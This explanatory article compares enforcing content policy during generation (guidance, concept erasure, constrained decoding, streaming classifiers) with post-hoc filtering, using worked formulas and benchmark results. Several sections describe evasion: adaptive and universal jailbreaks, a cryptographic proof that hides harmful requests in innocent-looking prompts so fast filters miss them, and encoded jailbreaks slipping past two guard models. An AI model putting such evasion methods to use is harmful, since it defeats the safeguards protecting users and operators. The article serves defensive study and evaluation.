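# Enforcing content policy during generation versus filtering afterward in image and text models

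## What do "during generation" and "afterward" mean?

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. The company that offers the model normally sets a content policy, which is a set of written rules on what the model may not produce, such as sexual images of real people, graphic gore or instructions for building weapons. The company can enforce this policy during generation, by shaping the output while the model is producing it, or afterward, by having a second program check the finished output before a user gets it.

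Users notice when a filter wrongly withholds a finished answer, but they may never find out that steering during generation has wrongly altered one. The boundary between the two approaches depends on how the model builds its output, which differs greatly between image and text models.

### From noise to picture

Diffusion is the dominant approach to high-quality image generation, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). Developers mix real pictures with random noise and train a neural network on the mixtures. In the common version that the report describes, the mixture at noise level $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is the noise. At $t = 0.7$, for example, the network receives 30 percent picture and 70 percent noise. It learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise.

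Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the routine that drives the network, starts from pure noise at $t = 1$. At each step the network takes the current image $x_i$, the noise level $t_i$ and a numerical encoding $c$ of the prompt, and outputs a direction $v$. The sampler then moves the image a short way:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\,v(x_i; t_i, c)$$

Since $t$ falls from 1 to 0, the bracket is negative and each step moves the image away from noise. The image becomes slightly less noisy with each step until it is finished (*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, 2026). Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) use 50 steps in their main experiments in *Concept Removal Guidance*.

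Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, call this a coarse-to-fine process because rough structure comes first and detail later. A developer can intervene at any point, but a half-finished image is a noisy blur, so any check on it has to use an estimate of the finished picture. The network can produce this estimate at every step, though early estimates are poor.

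### One token after another

A language model builds its answer from left to right out of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), which come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example with a four-token vocabulary. After the input "refund order please", "lookup_order" has a score of 2.5, "escalate_case" 1.35, "ask_clarify" 1.0 and "deny_request" −1.0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. The decoder, the routine that selects the token, makes one random draw from that distribution and appends the result to the text. The calculation then repeats on the longer text.

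Developers routinely adjust the distribution before the draw. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens it. The probability of "lookup_order" rises to 86.9 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3 percent at 2.0. Top-k and top-p, two other common settings, keep only the most likely tokens, set the rest to zero and rescale what remains. Developers use these settings to control variety and coherence, but they can also enforce a policy by adjusting the distribution at the same point.

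A half-finished text answer is readable, unlike a half-denoised image, and most chat services display text as the model generates it. The user can therefore see a violation before the model has finished.

Not every image generator uses diffusion. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also covers models that cut an image into tokens and predict them in order, and hybrids in which a token-predicting model plans the picture and a diffusion model renders it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece from the pieces before it, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded natively in that model. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, the final image builds up line by line from top to bottom. Text methods could therefore in principle carry over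 to some image models, but the image methods described below were developed around diffusion.

### One request through a service

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for a picture of a 1916 field hospital and a paragraph to go with it. The provider's policy bans gore but allows historical scenes of injury.

A service can first apply the policy to the prompt. A classifier, a model that only assigns labels or scores, can reject the request before generation starts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) receives the prompt at the same time as the assistant, and the surrounding software uses the guard's label to decide whether to interrupt the conversation. A service can also alter the prompt and let it through, for instance by putting a safety instruction in front of it. *CASCADE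 Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists this as a separate stage. A prompt check cannot inspect an output that does not exist yet, so it can miss a gory picture that the model produces from the teacher's innocent wording.

The model's trained behavior comes next. Refusal training means fine-tuning a language model (training it further, on chosen examples) so that it declines requests that violate the policy. The closest equivalent for image models is concept erasure, in which developers change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that it no longer renders a chosen subject. Choi and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights through further training, and weight editing, which directly computes new values for the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. Instead of declining a request for the erased subject, the model produces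 a picture of something else.

Guidance changes each step of an image model's sampling to move the result away from prohibited content. Ordinary image generation already uses guidance to make the picture fit the prompt better. The network predicts one direction with the prompt and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. To enforce a policy, the developer adds a prediction for a description of the prohibited content ("blood, wounds") and has the sampler move away from it. A separate classifier trained on noisy images can supply the direction instead. Lai and colleagues treat this classifier guidance as an addition at sampling time, made without changing the image model's weights.

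The counterpart for text is constrained decoding, which removes or reweights possible next tokens while the model writes. In the refund example, a rule against "escalate_case" would cut its probability from 20.2 percent to zero and rescale the rest, raising "lookup_order" from 63.7 to 79.8 percent. Developers already use constrained decoding to enforce formats. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines grammar-constrained decoding as allowing only tokens that keep the output valid under a grammar such as a JSON schema. A content policy is harder to enforce this way because a prohibited paragraph can consist entirely of permitted words, so the decoder needs some score that predicts whether the sentence in progress will violate the policy.

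Last, a post-hoc classifier checks the finished output and can block it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a check on the final image, as well as checks on the request and any uploaded images. Some services use a second language model at this stage, which can revise the answer or reject it.

### Cases that straddle the line

Timing alone does not separate these methods. It helps to ask as well what each one can change.

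| Method | Where it sits | When it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Language model's weights | At every token | Which tokens are likely |
| Concept erasure | Image model's weights | At every sampling step | Direction of the step |
| Guidance | Sampler | At every sampling step | Direction of the step |
| Constrained decoding | Decoder | At every token | Which tokens are available or likely |
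| Streaming classifier | Beside the language model | While the model writes | Whether writing continues |
| Post-hoc classifier | Behind the model | After the last step | Whether the user gets the output |

Streaming classifiers are hard to place in either category. They address a problem described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). If a service displays text as the model writes it and runs a classifier only at the end, the user may have read a prohibited passage before the classifier flags it. Withholding the answer until the check is complete prevents this but makes the user wait. A streaming classifier instead scores the text while the model is writing and can stop it partway. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the classifier's output for each new token as a verdict, safe or unsafe, and an action, continue or block. Generation is unaffected as long as the action is "continue".

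*SentGuard* (2026) treats the distinction as one of scheduling. A classifier can run after every token of an answer or only once after the last token, which is a post-hoc check. SentGuard runs at the end of each sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed, while the model is already writing the next one. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) is more closely tied to generation because it takes its risk score from the same computation that predicts the next token. The score still goes to the surrounding software, which can stop the answer but does not choose a different word. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, a response stopped by a streaming classifier ends with the stop reason "refusal", even though the model's training did not cause the stop.

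So a streaming classifier runs during generation but acts as a filter. Unlike a check on the finished text, it has to classify text that is still incomplete. If the teacher's paragraph has reached "The surgeon picked up the saw and", the rest might be gore or a remark about the shortage of ether. Stopping there may cut off a legitimate lesson, but waiting until the content is clear may let the prohibited part through.

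Trained behavior is also set at one stage and takes effect at another. The developer fixes the weights before the first request arrives, and they are the same for every user of that version of the model, but they affect the output only during generation, when the model uses them to compute every token probability and sampling direction. A provider that revises its policy must therefore train or edit the model again to change this behavior, whereas a new guidance prompt or classifier threshold can apply to the next request.

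Classifiers can be used during generation as well as for filtering afterward. A classifier that supplies the direction for guidance changes the image as it is generated, while one applied to the finished image can only determine whether it is released or withheld.

### What the tests measure

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce prohibited output. An adversarial attempt, or jailbreak, is a prompt designed to get past the safeguards. The rate is hard to interpret without more information.

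The reported success rate of an attack depends partly on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output violates the policy. Choi and colleagues count an image as a success for the attacker when NudeNet, a nudity classifier, scores it above 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 could raise the reported rate for the same images. For text, Luo and Han note that early keyword-based judges were often wrong, and that the language models that have largely replaced them both flag acceptable outputs and miss violations.

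The other is the counting rule. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and a tester makes ten independent attempts per prohibited request. Averaged over attempts, the attack success rate is 5 percent. If a request counts as broken when any of its ten attempts succeeds, the rate is about 40 percent ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Researchers report both figures as the attack success rate. Luo and Han address this by fixing the number of queries for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

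The kind of attack also matters. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested, which makes it a harder test than a list of old prompts. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most prohibited questions in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to start over with each question.

Overblocking means blocking or refusing content that the policy permits. When the model itself declines, this is usually called over-refusal. The teacher's field hospital would be an example if a classifier mistook bandages for gore. Testers measure overblocking by submitting permitted requests and reporting the share that fails. The choice of requests strongly affects the result. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench use harmless prompts close to the boundary of what is permitted, where mistakes are more likely than in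 everyday use. This measure mostly misses the effects of guidance and concept erasure, because those methods block nothing. If they spoil a permitted picture, the damage is counted as a loss of quality, provided someone measures it. Choi and colleagues measure it for painting styles by checking whether a model that should no longer imitate Van Gogh can still imitate Rembrandt.

For images, quality usually means some mixture of three scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures the distance between two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a list of numerical features, and the tester compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

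$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the generated images are, as a set, closer to a reference set. FID can't be used to grade a single image, and it doesn't depend on the prompt. Many papers use real photographs as the reference, but Choi and colleagues use the unprotected model's own output, so a low FID there means the protection changed the output little, not necessarily that the images are good.

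CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one numerical space, and the score rises as the two get closer together. The measure is rough, so if the prompt specifies two nurses, a picture with four may score almost as high as a picture with two. TIFA is more exact. A language model uses the prompt to write questions about objects, counts and attributes (Is there a tent? How many nurses are there? Is the tent white?), a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Wu and colleagues consider FID and CLIP-based scores increasingly insufficient for current models, which can produce photorealistic pictures and still get spatial relations wrong.

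This field has no commonly used equivalent of FID for text. Luo and Han use AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the protected model's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's. The score is the share of comparisons the protected model wins, corrected for length because judges tend to favor longer answers.

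## Would a perfect guide and a perfect filter produce the same outputs?

A perfect guide and a perfect filter would produce the same outputs under two conditions. The filter must have the model try again each time it rejects an output, and at every step the guide must have the exact probability that the unfinished output will end up permitted. A filter that only blocks outputs doesn't meet the first condition, and no practical guide fully meets the second.

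### The distribution both should reach

For a given prompt, a model assigns some probability $P(w)$ to every possible output $w$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of outputs that the policy permits. The natural target is the model's own distribution, conditioned on the output being permitted:

$$P^{\mathcal{L}}(w) = \frac{P(w)}{Z} \ \text{ for } w \in \mathcal{L}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w' \in \mathcal{L}} P(w')$$

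Prohibited outputs get probability zero. $Z$ is the probability that a single unfiltered output would comply. Dividing by $Z$ multiplies the probability of every permitted output by the same factor, so a permitted paragraph that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) treats this property as the difference between proper conditioning and merely producing valid text.

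Rejection sampling reaches the target distribution exactly. The model produces a complete output, a checker discards it if it violates the policy, and the model tries again until an output passes. If $Z$ is the probability that a draw is permitted, the procedure ends with a particular permitted output $w$ on the first draw with probability $P(w)$, on the second with probability $(1-Z)P(w)$, and so on, which adds up to $P(w)/Z$. It takes $1/Z$ draws on average, which is about 1.05 when 95 percent of outputs are permitted but far more when few are. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 followed the required grammar. At that rate, a usable file takes about 250 draws on average.

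A filter that blocks without redrawing returns nothing in a fraction $1-Z$ of cases. The outputs it releases follow the target distribution, so a user who retries until an answer passes is doing rejection sampling by hand.

If the classifier makes mistakes, redrawing can let more violations through. Suppose that only 1 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are permitted, and that the classifier passes all of them but also passes 1 percent of the violations. If the service blocks after one failed draw, the user receives a violation in about 1 percent of requests. If it redraws until something passes, the user always gets an answer, but about half of those answers are violations ($0.0099 / (0.01 + 0.0099)$). Blocking is therefore much safer than retrying for prompts that mostly lead to prohibited content.

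### Why masking gives a different result

Masking, the simplest form of constrained decoding, removes every token that would make a violation unavoidable and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every finished text then complies, but the texts don't follow the target distribution.

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 90 percent and B with probability 10 percent. The policy permits only 10 percent of the continuations after A and all of them after B. The permitted share is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, so rejection sampling needs about 5.3 draws on average.

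| First token | Model's probability | Permitted afterward | Share after rejection sampling | Share after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 47% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 53% | 10% |

Masking does not change the first token's probabilities because A can still lead to a permitted output. The decoder removes nine tenths of the probability only at the next position, after it has chosen A.

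In general, masking gives a permitted text the probability $P(w)/\prod_i Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the permitted share of the next-token probability at position $i$. That product differs from text to text. In the example, masking multiplies the probability of each permitted text that starts with A by 10 and leaves those that start with B unchanged, while rejection sampling multiplies both by 5.3. Masking therefore favors texts that came close to a violation, because they passed through positions with a small $Z_i$.

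*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from code completion, in which a model had to name a function that computes the rank of a matrix. Its most likely answer, matrix_rank, had a probability of 57.44 percent but no longer existed in the installed version of the library. The correct replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, had 19.21 percent, and the unrelated matrix_power had 0.20 percent. Masking raised matrix_power to 57.70 percent. The decoder had allowed "matrix" as an opening because some valid names begin that way, and once it ruled out "rank", "power" was the most likely token left. Conditioning on a valid name would have raised the correct replacement to at least 45 percent.

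Masking can also leave a model with no sensible way to continue. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five characters, under which a model might write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and be unable to finish the last word.

A perfect guide avoids this by looking ahead. It weights each candidate token by the probability $c$ that a text continuing from there will end up permitted:

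$$P^{\mathcal{L}}(a \mid u) = P(a \mid u)\,\frac{c(ua)}{c(u)}$$

Here $u$ is the text so far, $a$ is the candidate token, and dividing by $c(u)$ rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. The weights become 0.09 and 0.10, or 47 and 53 percent after rescaling. These are the same probabilities as with rejection sampling, and the model needs only one draw. But $c$ is hard to compute because it is an average of the filter's verdicts over every possible continuation. A guide this good therefore needs both a perfect filter and a way to predict its verdicts.

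### Recovering exactness at lower cost

Several recent methods get closer to the target without computing $c$ in advance. After each rejection, adaptive rejection sampling removes the failed beginning from all future draws. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) extends this with a method called CARS. At each position a draw passes through, CARS records every next token that would have been invalid and subtracts the probability of those tokens from the beginnings that lead to them.

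In the A/B example, suppose the violation is visible at the second token. The first draw has an 81 percent chance of failing, always after A. If it fails, CARS records the invalid tokens after A, which lowers the probability of choosing A from 90 to 47 percent, and every later draw succeeds. The first permitted text takes 1.81 draws on average instead of 5.3, and its distribution is still exact. In Parys and colleagues' tests on generating inputs that expose software bugs, ordinary adaptive rejection sampling sometimes still rejected more than 99 percent of draws after 1,000 samples, while CARS lowered the rejection rate to between 70 and 95 percent after 100 samples.

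Lipkin and colleagues apply adaptive rejection to one token at a time. Their decoder draws a token, checks it, and removes it if it is invalid, so it doesn't have to check the whole vocabulary. Used alone, this gives the same results as masking, including the distortion. But it also gives an unbiased estimate of $Z_i$, which sequential Monte Carlo can use to correct the text as a whole. This technique runs several drafts in parallel, weights each by its $Z_i$ values, then duplicates drafts with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of 100 drafts in the example, about 90 would start with A and have a weight of 0.1 each, and about 10 would start with B and have a weight of 1 each. The total weights are 9 and 10, which restores the 47 to 53 split. With only a few drafts, the correction is approximate.

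Two other methods start from a masked text and revise it. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues repeatedly rewrite the text from a random point onward, and accept or reject each rewrite based on the model's probabilities for the old and new versions. The result converges on the target as the number of rewrites grows. Li and colleagues' decoder backtracks when most of the model's probability for what comes next falls on invalid options. In the matrix case, it keeps the opening "matrix" less than 1 percent of the time and otherwise chooses another opening.

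These methods were built for code, database queries and molecules, where a program can determine whether a text is valid, often before it is complete. Content policies have no such checker. CARS also saves the most when a developer wants many outputs for one prompt, but a chat service usually generates only one.

### The same calculation for an image

Rejection sampling works on images without changes, but each draw requires a full run of the sampler. If each image takes 50 steps and 19% of images are permitted, getting a permitted image takes about 263 steps on average.

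The equation for exact guidance uses the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$. It points in the direction in which the image would most quickly become more probable. The direction $v$ that the network predicts contains the same information: with the mixing formula from the previous section, the score is $-(x_t + (1-t)v)/t$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a noisy image on the condition that the finished image is permitted:

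$$p_t(x_t \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{p(\text{permitted} \mid x_t)\; p_t(x_t)}{p(\text{permitted})}$$

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the denominator, which doesn't depend on $x_t$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid \text{permitted}) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(\text{permitted} \mid x_t)$$

The model already supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the guidance. The probability inside it is the chance that this noisy image will turn into a permitted one, and it plays the same role as $c$ does for text. Developers often multiply the guidance term by a strength setting. Only a strength of 1 matches the formula, and a higher one pushes images farther from prohibited content than conditioning requires.

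Lai and colleagues describe this term as generally intractable. It is an average of verdicts over all the finished images that $x_t$ could still become. At $t = 0.95$, when almost everything is still noise, the same image might become either an open wound or a nurse beside a tent. An exact calculation would have to account for all these possibilities at every step.

The usual shortcut is to apply an ordinary classifier to a single estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) calls this a plug-in approximation, because one estimate replaces the average. The estimate is roughly the mean of the possible finished images, and the mean of different images may resemble none of them. If half of them contain a red wound, each in a different place, the mean might contain only a pink haze. A classifier could rate that mean image as almost certainly permitted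 when the finished image has only a 50 percent chance of being permitted.

The error comes from computing $f(\mathbb{E}[x])$ where the exact formula needs $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$. The difference is known as the Jensen gap, and *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) bounds it for smooth functions:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - f(\mathbb{E}[x]) \le \frac{L}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2$$

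Here $L$ limits how quickly the slope of $f$ can change, and the last factor is the spread of the possible finished images around their mean. That spread is normally largest at the start of sampling and shrinks as the noise disappears, so the guarantee is weakest during the early steps, which also settle the rough structure of the image.

A classifier trained on noisy images avoids the single estimate, since an ideal one would output $p(\text{permitted} \mid x_t)$ directly. However, it must be trained for every noise level, and *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports substantial noise in the gradients from both approaches. Even a perfect guidance term would leave a small error, because the equation describes a continuous process and a real sampler takes a limited number of steps.

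### Can a much cheaper filter be perfect?

The comparison so far has assumed a filter that makes no mistakes. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, nobody can guarantee such a filter if it has to be much faster than the model. Their proof assumes that a standard kind of cryptography is secure.

The cryptographic tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed number of sequential steps to solve, however many processors are available. The classic version starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. With $n = 5 \times 11$ and $r = 2$, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent from $2^{10} = 1024$ to 24 and get the same answer faster. With large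 primes and a large $t$, the saving is enormous, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut without the primes.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A language model makes random choices as it writes a prompt, and the attacker replaces this randomness with a puzzle and an encrypted request that look just as random. A model with enough time can recover the random choices from the text, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a fast filter can't.

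The theorem starts with any model $M$ that spends on the order of $t$ steps per token and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It establishes that there are a modified model $M'$ and a source of adversarial prompts for which three things hold:

- $M'$ responds to the disguised prompt almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the harmful request in plain words.
- $M'$ responds to nearly all innocent prompts just as $M$ does.
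- No filter that runs in far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, can distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

The main objection is that $M'$ is an artificial model, with a routine that looks for hidden puzzles and acts on what it finds in them. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, points out that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. Ball and colleagues reasonably answer that a regulator or customer who can't inspect a model's weights needs a filter that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample defeats the guarantee. They add that an attacker needs no secret agreement with the model. Their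 argument is much weaker for a company that filters its own model and knows how it trained it.

The required speed gap is also larger than any fixed factor. A filter with a tenth of the model's running time takes $t/10$ steps, which for large $t$ is far more than $t^{\varepsilon}$. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, conference version) cites the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as an example of a filter far smaller than the models it protects, but the theorem doesn't directly cover a guard that is smaller by a fixed factor. Nor does it show that a filter as powerful as the model would be enough, and Marinov and Fitzgerald note that adversarial inputs might fool such a filter too.

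The theorem proves that certain prompts exist for certain models, but it gives no estimate of how often users would send them or how often a given filter misses ordinary violations. It is consistent with a classifier that catches 99.9 percent of attacks in a test and with one that catches half. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is right that filters much weaker than the model come with no guarantee, but the "always" in its title extends the result to all filter-based systems, which is more than the theorem proves.

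Ball and colleagues prove that for some model and some measure of harm, an output filter can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it sees both prompt and answer and runs longer than the model. The result is limited because the proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. The harm lies in a hidden message that only a very long computation can extract. The researchers acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. The result is thus most relevant to outputs such as a business plan with a subtle discriminatory effect, and has little bearing on a gory paragraph that any reader would recognize. In the hard cases, a guide that relies on an efficient classifier can't detect the hidden harm either.

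The conference version adds a small experiment with two real filters, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion). Llama Guard let through 34 percent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and between 66 and 88 percent with simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79 percent in plain text and between 78 and 92 percent when encoded. This confirms that a filter can miss a request it can't decode, but the experiment covers only two small filters and doesn't test the theorem, which concerns every sufficiently fast filter.

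Follow-up work has mostly extended the argument. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output-filter result in a broader formal framework. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues on practical grounds that external guards miss useful signals inside the model. Access to those signals removes one of the theorem's assumptions, but a monitor that uses them might still fail.

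Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit experimentally. They note that training usually makes prohibited outputs less likely without bringing their probability to zero. They then allowed filters more and more queries for choosing among a model's candidate answers. The rate of harmful answers fell as the number of queries grew, but leveled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. This is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because they used a list of keywords to identify harmful answers. Such a list can flag a harmless answer because of a single word, and such errors could keep the measured rate above zero even with a perfect filter.

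## How well does guidance keep image models within a policy?

Guidance can keep most nudity out of an image model's output if the operator names the concept in advance and the attacker hasn't studied the defense. In one 2026 comparison, the best method cut the attack success rate on a set of adversarial prompts from 85.4 to 2.6 percent. The same method did much worse on violence, and some other guidance methods had almost no effect on models that generate an image in four or eight steps.

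### Subtracting a concept

The starting point is classifier-free guidance, the ordinary prompt guidance that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the old open model on which most of these tests run, predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in an image instead of the direction $v$, but the arithmetic is the same. With $\epsilon_c$ for the prediction with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the one without it, the sampler uses

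$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where the scale $s$ is above 1. To keep something out, the operator writes a second prompt, the negative prompt, and the sampler subtracts its direction with a fixed weight $\lambda$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_c - \lambda\,(\epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a separate negative prompt is necessary. The text encoders in these models handle negation badly, so a request for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a mustache almost always produces one with a mustache. Putting "a mustache" in the negative prompt avoids the problem.

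No single guidance weight $\lambda$ is right for every image. Let $p$ be the chance that the current noisy image will end up showing the prohibited concept. Exact guidance follows the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, which equals $-\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The negative prompt estimates the gradient of $\log p$, so the weight should be the odds, $p/(1-p)$. The odds are about 0.01 for a harmless landscape with $p$ at 1 percent, and 19 for an adversarial prompt that has nearly produced a nude, with $p$ at 95 percent. A fixed weight of 1 is right only when $p$ is 50 percent. It is about 100 times too strong for the landscape and 19 times too weak for the adversarial prompt.

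Koulischer and colleagues checked this on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. A weight based on the odds reproduced the target distribution, while a fixed weight missed it completely, though they caution that the failure may be less drastic for images, which have many more dimensions. In *Signed Rectified Flow*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2026) saw both errors in two dimensions. A weak fixed weight left samples near the prohibited cluster, and a strong one pushed them into regions where permitted examples are rare.

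### Attempts to set the right strength

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at a variable weight. They had found that Stable Diffusion often produces images that break a policy even when the prompt doesn't call for them. The prompt "japanese body" gave nude images more than 75 percent of the time, compared with an average of 35 percent for the same prompt with 50 different countries.

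The method's negative prompt lists 20 terms, including hate, nudity, blood, suffering and weapons. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed grid of numbers, and for each number the method compares the model's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for the list. If the difference is below a threshold, the method pushes the image away from the listed terms, with a weight equal to the size of the difference times a large constant, capped at 1. Otherwise the weight is zero. A warm-up period turns off this guidance during the first steps to preserve the composition, and a momentum term strengthens pushes that continue in the same direction. Four presets, from weak to max, combine these settings.

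In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) found two faults in this rule. The cap is too low for very unsafe prompts, and because the weight grows with the difference, it is smallest where the prompt and the list agree most. In their tests, which averaged the results of four classifiers, the max preset cut unsafe images from 25.2 to 10.0 percent on 4,703 prompts from real users, and from 78.5 to 33.8 percent on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts. FID on ordinary captions rose from 19.4 to 33.9, a considerable loss of image quality.

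Dynamic Negative Guidance, Koulischer and colleagues' own method, estimates $p$ as the image develops, starting from a low prior probability. After each step, it compares how well the predictions with and without the negative prompt fit the change just made to the image, and raises $p$ if the prediction with the negative prompt fits better. In a demonstration with Stable Diffusion, the weight dropped to zero when the negative prompt was unrelated to the image.

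However, the odds are very sensitive to small errors when $p$ is close to 1. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the weight from 49 to 99, which roughly doubles the strength of the guidance. Choi and colleagues also found that with free-text prompts the estimate rarely gets close to 1, so the guidance has little effect unless the operator strengthens it with a temperature setting. Liao and colleagues use a similar ratio and cap the weight. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 they cut the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 15.2 to 6.3 percent, but they had already fine-tuned the model on safe images.

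The Safe Denoiser, a 2025 method, arrives at the same odds from the training data. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts the idea to text, describes how it splits the data into a large safe set and a small unsafe one. A denoiser estimates the average clean image behind a noisy one. If $w$ is the chance that the noisy image came from the unsafe set, the overall average is a mixture of the safe and unsafe averages, and solving for the safe one gives

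$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{all}} + \frac{w}{1-w}\,(E_{\text{all}} - E_{\text{unsafe}})$$

This is exact but impractical, because calculating the weight would mean comparing the noisy image with most of the training set at every step (*The Tokens Strike Back*, 2026).

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, bring several such methods into one framework and conclude that guidance must be strong in a critical window early in sampling and should then fade to zero. In tests reported in *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), adding that paper's method to Safe Latent Diffusion cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion, another set of adversarial prompts, from 88.1 to 29.7 percent and barely changed FID.

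Earlier work favored starting guidance later. Safe Latent Diffusion deliberately skips the first steps. According to Guo and Du's *VSF* (2025), Ban and colleagues (2024) found that a negative prompt applied very early can induce the unwanted content, and that applying it later worked better. Their finding and Safety-Guided Flow's may both be right. Ban and colleagues studied negative prompts, whereas Safety-Guided Flow pushes away from unsafe reference data, which may give a more reliable direction while the image is still mostly noise.

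*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt rather than the noisy image. At each step, a safety classifier scores the predicted finished image, and the method shifts the encoding to raise that score. Na and colleagues chose to adjust the encoding because the classifier's score only approximates the true probability of safety, and the resulting distortion was smaller than when they adjusted the image. The classifier must still recognize prohibited content in a blurry early estimate, which becomes a serious weakness when there are few steps.

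### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues replace the probability with a score that they call concept presence. It compares three predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with the negative prompt. For a single step, leaving out a constant, it is

$$\lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_c - \epsilon_- \rVert^2$$

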